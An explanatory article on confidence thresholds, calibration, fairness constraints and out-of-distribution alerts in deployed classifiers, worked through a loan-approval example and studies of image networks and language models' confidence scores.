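# Confidence thresholds, fairness constraints and out-of-distribution alerts in deployed decision models

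## From a score to a decision, and where the three guardrails sit

A classifier is a computer model that assigns cases to categories, using patterns in past examples whose category is known. Banks use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, benefit agencies to pick claims for investigation, hospitals to choose which scans a doctor should read again, and police forces to find possible matches for a face. Mistakes in these settings harm people, so developers commonly put technical guardrails around the model. A confidence threshold withholds the automatic answer when it is doubtful. A fairness constraint limits how far errors or outcomes may differ between groups of people. An out-of-distribution (OOD) alert flags cases from a different source or population than the training data.

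All three guardrails depend on the classifier's input data or its scores, so it helps to see first how the classifier scores a case and how that score leads to a decision.

### Scores and decision thresholds

Most classifiers first compute a score, such as the estimated probability that an applicant will default. A separate rule then compares the score with a decision threshold, the value at which the outcome changes from "approve" to "refuse". The score need not come from machine learning. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, uses the example of body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared, with anyone above 30 treated as at risk of diabetes. This score is crude, and it tends to be too high for tall people, so its mistakes affect them more than others.

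The ideal score for a loan would be the true frequency of default among people with exactly the applicant's recorded characteristics. No lender has that, since a detailed enough form describes nobody except the applicant, but the ideal makes it clear what the threshold is for. Write p for the probability of default. Approving the loan costs the lender, on average, p times the loss from a default. Refusing it costs (1 − p) times the profit forgone on a customer who would have repaid. Refusal is the cheaper choice once

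p > (cost of refusing a repayer) ÷ (cost of refusing a repayer + cost of a missed default).

If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 1/2. If a missed default costs three times as much as a lost good customer, the threshold drops to 1/4. Choosing the threshold therefore requires a judgement about which error is worse, and that judgement can't be learned from training data.

*CredWise* (2026) follows one applicant through a credit-risk system of this kind. The raw score was 0.90. Calibration, which adjusts scores to match observed frequencies, lowered it to 0.61. The decision threshold was 0.23, so the system predicted default and labelled the applicant high risk. (By the formula above, 0.23 would suit a lender that loses a little over three times as much on a missed default as on a lost customer.) Both scores are above the threshold, so calibration did not change the decision, but a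 loan officer reading the file would see a 61% chance of default instead of 90%.

Institutions also change their thresholds. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from US lenders, dropped the minimum credit score of 620 for loans that go through its automated underwriting software, Desktop Underwriter (*Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)*, 2025). For new applications from 16 November 2025, the software relies on its own analysis of risk factors instead. An applicant with a score of 610 would have failed the minimum on 15 November but not on 16 November, even if their circumstances were the same.

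Almost any kind of model can produce the score. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks. For credit scoring, these banks mainly used models based on decision trees, which reach a score through a series of splits on the applicant's data. They used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. The supervisors warn against generalising from this small sample. Scans and faces call for networks built for images. Language models have also started to do classification. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, used models of up to eight billion parameters to classify restaurant reviews, emotions and hateful posts.

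### The loan example

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. The base rate, meaning the share of applicants who will default, is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. A missed default costs the lender three times as much as a lost good customer, so the model flags every application that scores above a decision threshold of 0.25. The lender refuses flagged applications unless a guardrail intervenes. The model flags 60% of the defaulters in each group, and half of the applicants it flags would default.

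| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Would default | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Flagged | 960 | 480 | 1,440 |
| Flagged, would default (true positives) | 480 | 240 | 720 |
| Flagged, would repay (false positives) | 480 | 240 | 720 |
| Not flagged, would default (false negatives) | 320 | 160 | 480 |
| Not flagged, would repay (true negatives) | 6,720 | 1,360 | 8,080 |
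| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% | 8.2% |

"Positive" means that the predicted outcome, here default, is true, even though that is bad news for the applicant. The true positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the model flags, 480 of 800 in group A. The false positive rate is the share of repayers whom it flags by mistake, 480 of 7,200 in group A. A real lender could not complete this table, because the applicants it refuses get no loan to repay or default on.

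Accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right, is a poor guide here. The model is right about 8,800 applications in 10,000, or 88%. Approving everybody would also be right 88% of the time, since 8,800 applicants would repay. But if each lost good customer costs one unit of money and each missed default costs three, the model's errors cost 2,160 units, while approving everybody costs 3,600.

The model catches the same share of defaulters in both groups, and its flags are right equally often in both. But because the groups have different base rates of default, a repayer in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused as a repayer in group A. Group B has half as many false positives as group A but less than a quarter as many repayers. If the model could lower group B's false positive rate to group A's 6.7% while still catching 60% of group B's defaulters, it would flag about 107 repayers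 there instead of 240. That would close the gap in false positive rates, but the model's flags would then be right about 69% of the time in group B, against 50% in group A.

Raising the decision threshold makes the lender refuse fewer repayers but miss more defaulters, and lowering it does the reverse. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter scores higher than a randomly chosen repayer. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect ranking. Researchers use the same measure for OOD alerts, with unfamiliar and familiar cases in place of defaulters and repayers.

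### One application, step by step

Suppose an applicant from group B requests a small personal loan. The size matters because, according to ECB Banking Supervision (2025), the banks in the 13 workshops use AI models to support human decisions about credit, and only small retail loans sometimes go through automatically.

The application first goes through an input check, which contains the OOD alert. Software compares the application with the training data, and if they differ too much, the system abstains, meaning that it passes the case to a person instead of answering automatically. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement as a filter in front of the model. The filter works with any model and leaves little doubt about why a case was held back, but it doesn't take into account where the model actually goes wrong. Many OOD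 methods are also not strictly in front of the model, because they use the classifier's internal values and so can run only after the model has processed the case.

The application passes, and the model gives it a score of 0.27.

The system next checks its confidence, a number meant to express how likely the classifier's own answer is to be right, and abstains if it falls below the confidence threshold. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, describe a widely used measure of confidence, the probability of the likeliest category. This measure doesn't suit the loan example, where a score of 0.27 makes repayment the likeliest outcome, with probability 0.73, but the lender's rule is to refuse because defaults are so expensive. When unequal costs have moved the decision threshold away from 1/2, the doubtful zone has to lie around that threshold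 instead. Two cut-offs on the same score can create such a zone. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) tests this idea on software that judges whether two records describe the same thing. Pairs with a high score count as matches automatically, pairs with a low score count as distinct, and a person reviews those in between. A loan application at 0.27, two hundredths above the decision threshold, would very likely fall between the cut-offs.

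If the zone is narrow enough to let the application through, the decision rule applies. A group-blind rule with a threshold of 0.25 for everyone would refuse it, while a group-aware rule that set group B's threshold at 0.30 would approve it. Developers can impose a fairness constraint at this step or during training, where it changes the score itself and isn't visible in the decision rule. Deleting group membership from the data does not ensure equal treatment because, as *Classification* explains, many features that each correlate slightly with group membership can together reveal it quite accurately.

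Each application ends in either an automatic outcome or a referral to a reviewer. Before that, the OOD alert tests whether the case resembles those the model learned from, and the confidence threshold tests whether the model's answer is likely to be right. The fairness constraint concerns whether errors or outcomes fall evenly across groups, which no one can test on a single application. The 15% false positive rate in group B, for example, describes 1,600 people. The constraint affects an individual applicant only through a model or threshold that someone chose earlier by considering the whole population.

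Real systems are less tidy. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* describes four results that Desktop Underwriter can return: Approve/Eligible, Approve/Ineligible, Refer with Caution, and Out of Scope. Out of Scope means that the software cannot underwrite that product, mortgage or borrower, so it works as a kind of input check. Refer with Caution is triggered by a high predicted risk, and the model may be confident in that prediction. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) ties the result to a greater risk of serious delinquency. The result is easy to confuse with abstention because it also leads to human review. The lender should check the data, correct and resubmit them if necessary, and may finally underwrite the loan by hand if the rules for that type of loan allow it. A confidence threshold, however, sends a case to human review because the prediction is doubtful,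 not because it is unfavourable.

### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

One check for cases the model should not handle is not enough, because a case can be ambiguous or novel without being both.

An ambiguous case is one whose recorded facts fit more than one outcome. For example, a salaried applicant might have moderate debts and two late payments. The training data include thousands of similar people, about a quarter of whom defaulted, but the form doesn't record what would separate the defaulters from the rest. A novel case is one unlike the training data. An applicant whose whole income comes from a source that no earlier borrower had might score 0.03, far from any threshold, but the model would have no good basis for that score.

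Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish ambiguous cases, which lie close to the boundary between categories, from novel ones, which lie far from the training data. They mention a medical system that withheld predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network trained only to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently misclassify an airplane if it has a feature that separates cats from dogs. The vocabulary is not quite settled. Hendrickx and colleagues also count cases as ambiguous when a model gets them wrong because it is too simple for the pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Many other writers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains however much data one collects, from epistemic uncertainty,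 which comes from what the model has not learned and shrinks with more data.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, networks were trained on handwritten digits, including some that could be read as more than one digit, and then shown pictures of clothing. Softmax entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over several digits, separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. But the clothing got values all over the range, and the same picture could get a low value from one network and a high value from another trained on the same data. Density measures how many training examples have internal representations close to the picture's. In a network with suitable constraints on those representations, density separated clothing from digits but not clear digits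 from ambiguous ones. In two networks without those constraints, it failed to separate clothing from digits as well.

So there is a case for using two scores, each with its own threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a standard collection of image benchmarks, with a system that first checks whether the input is familiar and then whether the predicted label can be trusted. Classifiers were more reliable with two scores than with one. The gains were clear when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but only marginal when they were similar. Part of the advantage is built into the main metric, which uses the best pair of thresholds in hindsight, so two scores can never do worse than one. The small gain on similar images seems more informative to me than the overall gain, since a lender's unfamiliar applicants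 will mostly resemble its familiar ones.

The distinction also affects what to do with a case after the system abstains. Mukherjee and colleagues propose automating cases where both kinds of uncertainty are low, collecting more data where the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, sending ambiguous cases to a person, and abstaining where both kinds are high. They measure the gaps by the disagreement among several small prediction modules, and ambiguity with a separate module trained to predict how much human annotators disagree. On restaurant reviews, in the smallest version of the system, the ambiguity measure had a correlation of 0.74 with annotators' uncertainty, as one would hope given its training. Disagreement among the prediction modules had a correlation of only 0.25 with actual errors, which is better than the 0.20 of a standard ensemble of networks but still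 a weak basis for deciding any single case.

In the loan example, an ambiguous case is risky to decide because the applicant will either repay or default and the model has to pick. With language models, ambiguity can also mislead, because a question may have several acceptable answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that the usual method, which treats high uncertainty as a sign of error, then predicts a mistake where there may be none. A confidence threshold on such a system would send acceptable answers to people for review.

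## Confidence scores and when they can be believed

A confidence threshold is applied to a numerical score. Classifiers can produce several such scores, and none of them is automatically the probability that the answer is right.

### Where the numbers come from

A neural network ends in one raw output per category, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

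pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The most common confidence score is the largest probability the model assigns to any category. Suppose a network sorts scans into normal, benign and malignant, and its logits for one scan are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the confidence is 0.665. Another score is the margin, the difference between the two largest probabilities, which is 0.42 here. With only two categories, the margin and the largest probability rank cases in the same order. With more, the rankings can differ, because the margin doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among categories after the top two.

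Both scores come from a single network, which may be wrong in a way that its own output doesn't reveal. Developers can instead train an ensemble, which is several networks with different random starting points, and average their probabilities or measure how far they disagree. This multiplies the computation needed for training. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gets a similar signal from one training run by comparing the final network with the copies that developers usually save during training. If the later copies still disagree with the final network about a case, the system abstains. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, this method ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well as an ensemble of five networks did.

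### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence level t, a fraction t of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. If the lender's scores are calibrated, 27% of the applicants who score 0.27 will default.

Suppose the lender's model first produced the raw scores below, and the lender rescaled them before applying its decision threshold of 0.25. The numbers are invented, but they add up to the totals in the loan example. The last three rows contain the 1,440 flagged applications.

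| Raw score | Applications | Mean raw score | Defaulters | Share defaulting | Mean score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 7,000 | 0.002 | 210 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 1,560 | 0.04 | 270 | 17% | 0.17 |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 800 | 0.22 | 280 | 35% | 0.35 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 400 | 0.69 | 240 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Above 0.90 | 240 | 0.96 | 200 | 83% | 0.83 |

The raw scores are too extreme at both ends. Applicants with a mean score of 0.04 default 17% of the time, and those with a mean score of 0.96 default only 83% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a table into one number:

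ECE = sum over bands of (share of cases in the band) × |observed frequency − mean score|.

For the raw scores, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.70 × 0.028 + 0.156 × 0.13 + 0.08 × 0.13 + 0.04 × 0.09 + 0.024 × 0.13, or about 0.057. Researchers usually compute ECE from the model's confidence in its predicted category, so the observed frequency is the share of predictions that are correct.

ECE depends on where one draws the bands, and it weights each band by the number of applicants in it. About a third of the 0.057 comes from the 7,000 safest applicants, whom the lender would approve either way. Averaging over all applicants can also hide opposite errors in groups A and B.

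### Temperature scaling

The rescaling in the last column is temperature scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes as the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a model after training. The developer runs the trained model on a calibration set, labelled cases kept out of training, and stores the logits. The developer then divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, and recomputes the softmax, adjusting T until the probabilities fit the true answers as well as possible. This usually means minimising the average of −ln(probability given to the true category). T then stays fixed for every new case.

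A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, the scan's confidence falls from 0.665 to 0.51, and with T = 0.5 it rises to 0.87. The most likely category stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that Platt scaling, a closely related method, learns a shift as well as a scale.

The lender's T is 2, so calibration halves the logit. For a model that outputs one probability p, the logit is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and halving it takes the square root of the odds. A raw score of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 3, or a probability of 0.25. The applicant who scored 0.27 had a raw score of 0.12, so the lender would have approved this applicant if it had applied its threshold of 0.25 to raw scores. Calibration reversed this applicant's outcome, although it did not change the CredWise applicant's. Temperature scaling is guaranteed to leave decisions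 unchanged only when the system always picks the most likely category.

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the image networks of the time were badly overconfident, and many later studies agreed, but newer networks can't be assumed to be overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. ConvNeXt, a newer design, was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the older model, which left ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated.

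The same authors also adapted networks to four kinds of medical image, with datasets ranging from 780 breast ultrasounds to 109,309 retinal scans. Recalibration worked about as well on skin images as on ordinary photographs, but less well on the other three kinds, so a hospital would have to draw up its own reliability table.

### Confidence from language models

Three common ways to get a confidence score from a language model are to read the probability of the answer's tokens (the word fragments the model generates), to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and to ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back.

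Token probabilities are softmax outputs that depend on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the probability of the same answers after different prompts, using five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. The mean probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a stated confidence. The prompt also changed how the answers ranked. The AUROC, here the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, averaged 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 on the same answers, so which method looked better could depend on the prompt. Neither was well calibrated, with a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.31 for token probabilities and 0.43 for stated confidence.

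Stated confidence works even with commercial models whose token probabilities are not available. But according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, so a threshold can do little to separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

Some large models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished four-option questions, using the Brier score, which is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per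 question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models in the test, came last at 0.367. These models are no longer the newest and the test is small, so I would not rely much on the ranking. But the spread is wide enough that a developer can't assume a recent model's stated confidence is usable.

Agreement across repeated answers can be a very unreliable sign that an answer is correct, because repetition only reveals errors that vary from one attempt to the next. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 course participants had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question in each run. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the runs. In 48% of those runs, the majority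 answer was wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent and, if anything, slightly more accurate. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but an exploratory check on three later Claude models found the same kind of overconfidence.

Training can improve or worsen calibration. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning aimed at calibration improved it. When confidence was averaged over the answers in the majority, ECE fell from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of questions and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones. Even after this fine-tuning, ECE on unfamiliar questions was slightly higher than it had been on familiar ones beforehand.

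### Ranking is a separate property

A threshold only divides cases into those above it and those below it, so right answers need to score higher than wrong ones, but the actual values don't matter.

A model can be calibrated without ranking applicants. If it gave every applicant a score of 0.12, the overall default rate, it would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate one applicant from another. The lender's raw scores are badly calibrated, but they put applicants in exactly the same order as the rescaled scores. If the threshold is rescaled in the same way, the same applicants fall on each side of it, because for any increasing function f, a score s is above a threshold τ exactly when f(s) is above f(τ).

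Calibration helps a lender that derives its threshold from costs, and a loan officer who reads the score as a probability. It does not improve the trade-off between coverage (the share of cases decided automatically) and selective risk (the error rate among those cases).

With three or more categories, there is a small exception in which changing the temperature T reverses which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the example of two inputs with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. Raising T flattens the probabilities. This lowers the second input's confidence less because one of its other categories is already almost as probable as the top one, whereas in the first input both other categories gain probability.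 Such reversals need finely matched logits, and Rabanser and Papernot expect them to be rare.

Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in a band with one value, so a threshold can no longer separate the cases in that band.

### How far real scores are from a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot compare each classifier with an ideal version of itself that gives the same answers but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share a of all cases, the ideal version makes no automatic errors up to coverage a. At a higher coverage c, its accuracy is a ÷ c. The loan model is right 88% of the time, so with a perfect ranking it could decide 8,800 of 10,000 applications without a mistake. At 95% coverage, its accuracy would be 0.88 ÷ 0.95, or about 92.6%.

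The gap is the ideal accuracy minus the real accuracy at the same coverage. Rabanser and Papernot derive an upper bound on it that holds with high probability:

gap ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical noise + residual slack.

Bayes noise is the error due to aleatoric uncertainty, which no model can remove. Approximation error arises when the model is too simple for the real pattern. Ranking error is the accuracy lost when the model answers the wrong cases because the score doesn't order them by how likely the model is to be right. Statistical noise comes from measuring on a finite test set of n cases and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The residual slack covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

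Three networks were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, to see what calibration contributes. The table shows Rabanser's figures for the gap, averaged over all coverage levels, followed by the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Confidence score | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
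| The same, temperature-scaled | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

In the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but did not reduce the gap. The ensemble reduced the gap by about a quarter, because averaging several networks changes how the cases are ranked by confidence. Moving from the small network to ResNet-18 reduced the gap far more than the ensemble did.

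A smaller experiment tested Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, on the MMLU exam questions. The average gap was 0.107 for the version with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for the one with 12 billion. The smaller version's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to Bayes noise. But they sorted the questions by how much humans and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably also contains questions that are merely hard.

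Much of the loan model's gap from the ideal could never be closed, because the ideal requires knowing who will default among people whose forms look the same, and no confidence score can do that. The parts of the budget also interact, since a larger model often reduces both approximation error and ranking error. The analysis also treats all mistakes as equally costly, although some cost the lender more than others.

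### What distribution shift does to confidence

A model is calibrated for a particular population. Suppose a recession doubles the default rate from 12% to 24%, while defaulters as a group have the same recorded characteristics as before, and so do repayers. The odds of default then rise by a factor of (0.24 ÷ 0.76) ÷ (0.12 ÷ 0.88), about 2.3, for every applicant. Applicants who score 0.27 now default 46% of the time instead of 27%. The model's scores haven't changed and still rank applicants correctly, but they now understate the risk of default.

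Other shifts damage the ranking as well. A network given inputs unlike its training data still divides a total probability of 1 among the categories it knows, and those probabilities may have little to do with whether its answer is right. Rabanser and Papernot measured this on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. The average gap rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.046 at medium severity and 0.106 at the highest severity.

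Recalibrating on old data may not help, and it can make calibration worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for geospatial images and found that a temperature fitted on clean images barely changed the ECE under added cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer image models, by 0.034 on the most heavily damaged photographs. This is probably because EVA is underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature raises its confidence. Damage to the images also raises confidence relative to accuracy, and the two effects add up.

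Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, ran a broader test on language models that choose from a fixed list of options. The prompt numbers the options, and the software turns the model's probabilities for the numbers into a distribution over the list. The main models were two versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the models on four tasks, including news topics and school science questions, fitted the temperature on held-out data from the same tasks, and then tested them in ten shifted settings. Some settings introduced new subjects, such as bank customers' messages with 77 possible intents. Others changed how common each answer was, added requests that fitted none of the intents, or altered the list of options.

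Before fine-tuning, the smaller model was right on 73.3% of the familiar tasks but only 18.4% of the banking messages, where its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.472. The larger model's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 55.4%. Fine-tuning cut the smaller model's average ECE under shift from 0.289 to 0.126, and temperature scaling cut it further to 0.087. These models were overconfident on both familiar and shifted data, so a correction fitted on one also suited the other. But the smaller model was still right on only 19.2% of the banking messages. On those messages and on a set of financial tweets, even the 5% of answers with the highest confidence were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no confidence threshold could reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

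The researchers also replaced the largest probability with a learned risk score from a small statistical model that predicted errors from the largest probability, the margin, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. They used the same procedure to set a threshold for each score, aiming for at most 10% errors among the answered cases, and ran 27 tests per model under shift. The smaller model missed the target in 15 tests with the largest probability and in 5 with the learned score. The larger model missed it in 5 and 3 tests, respectively. The tests shared questions, so their results are not independent.

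Within each setting, the two scores ranked right and wrong answers almost equally well. The improvement probably came from making scores comparable between tasks, since a top probability of 0.6 means something different with 4 options than with 77. Saeed and colleagues found no such advantage without fine-tuning, and the unadjusted top probability remained a reasonable choice there.

In one setting, the correct option was deleted from the list, so every answer was wrong. The full system, which added further warning signals to the learned score, still answered about 60% of those questions.

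## Setting the confidence threshold

A confidence score becomes a guardrail only when someone sets a threshold below which the system abstains. A developer can calculate the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews, or choose a tolerable error rate and look for a threshold that achieves it on labelled cases.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an early researcher on character recognition, published the cost-based method in 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives its general form. An answer's expected cost is the cost of each possible mistake times its probability, summed over all the mistakes. If r is the lowest expected cost of any answer and c is the cost of abstaining, the system should answer when r is below c and abstain when r is above c.

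If every error costs 1 and a review costs c, r is the probability that the most likely category is wrong, and the system should abstain when its confidence is below 1 − c. For example, if a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the confidence threshold is 0.9. The rule treats confidence scores as true probabilities, so the scores must be calibrated.

In the loan example the errors have unequal costs. Suppose the lender now estimates that a wrongly approved loan costs 5,000, a wrongly refused one 500 and a review 100, and that the reviewer is always right. This makes a missed default ten times as expensive as a lost customer, up from three times. Without reviewers, the decision threshold would therefore fall from 0.25 to 500 ÷ 5,500, or about 0.09. With reviewers, the lender has three options for an applicant with default probability p:

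- approving costs 5,000p on average,
- refusing costs 500(1 − p) on average,
- a review costs 100.

Approving costs no more on average than a review when p is at most 100 ÷ 5,000, or 2%, so the system needs at least 98% confidence to approve. Refusing costs no more than a review when 1 − p is at most 100 ÷ 500, or 20%, so it needs at least 80% confidence to refuse. A person reviews every applicant in between. For the applicant who scored 0.27, approval would cost 1,350 on average and refusal 365, so a review at 100 is the cheapest option.

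The table applies the rule to all 10,000 applications. The split is invented, but it fits the score bands given earlier for the loan model.

| Default probability | Applications | Would default | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or less | 4,000 | 40 | Approved | 200,000 |
| Between 2% and 80% | 5,840 | 1,022 | Reviewed | 584,000 |
| 80% or more | 160 | 138 | Refused | 11,000 |

The total is 795,000. A system without reviewers would approve about 7,000 applications and refuse 3,000, and its mistakes would cost about 2,055,000. But the saving depends on people reviewing 58% of all applications without mistakes.

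Suppose instead that the reviewer wrongly approves 10% of defaulters and wrongly refuses 10% of repayers. A review then costs

100 + 0.1 × 5,000p + 0.1 × 500(1 − p) = 150 + 450p.

The system should now approve applicants up to 3.3% and refuse them from 37%. The upper limit falls so far because a reviewer who sees many likely defaulters will approve some of them, at a cost of 5,000 each. If the reviewer errs 20% of the time, the limits are 4.9% and 21%, and the system automatically refuses the applicant at 0.27. At an error rate of about 39%, the review zone disappears. These calculations use the same error rate for every case, which is generous to the reviewer because the doubtful cases are probably hard for people too.

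### Targets instead of costs

Often nobody can quantify how bad each error is. A hospital, for example, would have to weigh a missed tumour against a few minutes of a radiologist's time. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives. The developer can set a limit on selective risk and maximise coverage within that limit, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk.

Franc and colleagues proved that both versions lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss is above a cut-off. For cases exactly at the cut-off, it may need to choose at random whether to abstain. Only the cut-off differs between the rules. A developer who sets a coverage target has therefore implicitly assigned a loss to abstaining, even if nobody has calculated it.

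The risk-coverage curve shows the available choices by plotting selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold falls. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces the curve to work by El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010. The next table gives these values for the loan model's original decisions, with a decision threshold of 0.25 and all errors counted equally. Coverage starts with the score band where the model's decisions are most often right, then expands to the other bands in order of decreasing accuracy.

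| Raw score band added | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 70% | 210 | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Above 0.90 | 72.4% | 250 | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 88% | 520 | 5.9% | 5.2% |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 92% | 680 | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 100% | 1,200 | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Most of the gain comes from abstaining on the last band. The model refuses these 800 applicants because of the unequal costs, although 65% of them would repay.

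Selective risk is an average over the accepted cases, so some of those cases are much riskier than the limit. A lender that tolerates a selective risk of 6% could run the system at 88% coverage. But the model is wrong about 17% of the 1,560 applicants in the third row, and the 7,000 very safe ones bring the average down.

### One number for the whole curve

Researchers who compare confidence scores don't know which threshold a user will choose, so they average the results over all thresholds. The usual measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked at random.

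Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. If only the most confident answer is wrong, selective risk is 100% when the system accepts one case and 10% when it accepts ten. Among 10,000 cases, that error adds about 14 times as much to the area as an error in the middle of the confidence ranking.

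A few confident errors can reverse a comparison based on AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, one of two confidence scores came with a more accurate classifier and ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, yet it had the worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors caused the early peaks in its curve. Many of the images behind such confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the worse AURC partly reflected flaws in the data.

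Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, the share of all cases that the system both accepts and gets wrong. The last column of the table above shows it. Its denominator doesn't shrink as coverage falls, so the most confident error counts only twice as much as one in the middle. The area under this new curve, the AUGRC, is the rate of undetected errors averaged over all coverage levels. When all errors count equally, it depends only on accuracy and ranking:

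AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)².

AUROC here is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. For the loan model, with an accuracy of 0.88 and an AUROC of about 0.84 between the bands, the AUGRC is 0.024. A random ranking of the same decisions would give 0.060 and a perfect one 0.007. Improving either accuracy or ranking always improves the AUGRC, which isn't true of the AURC.

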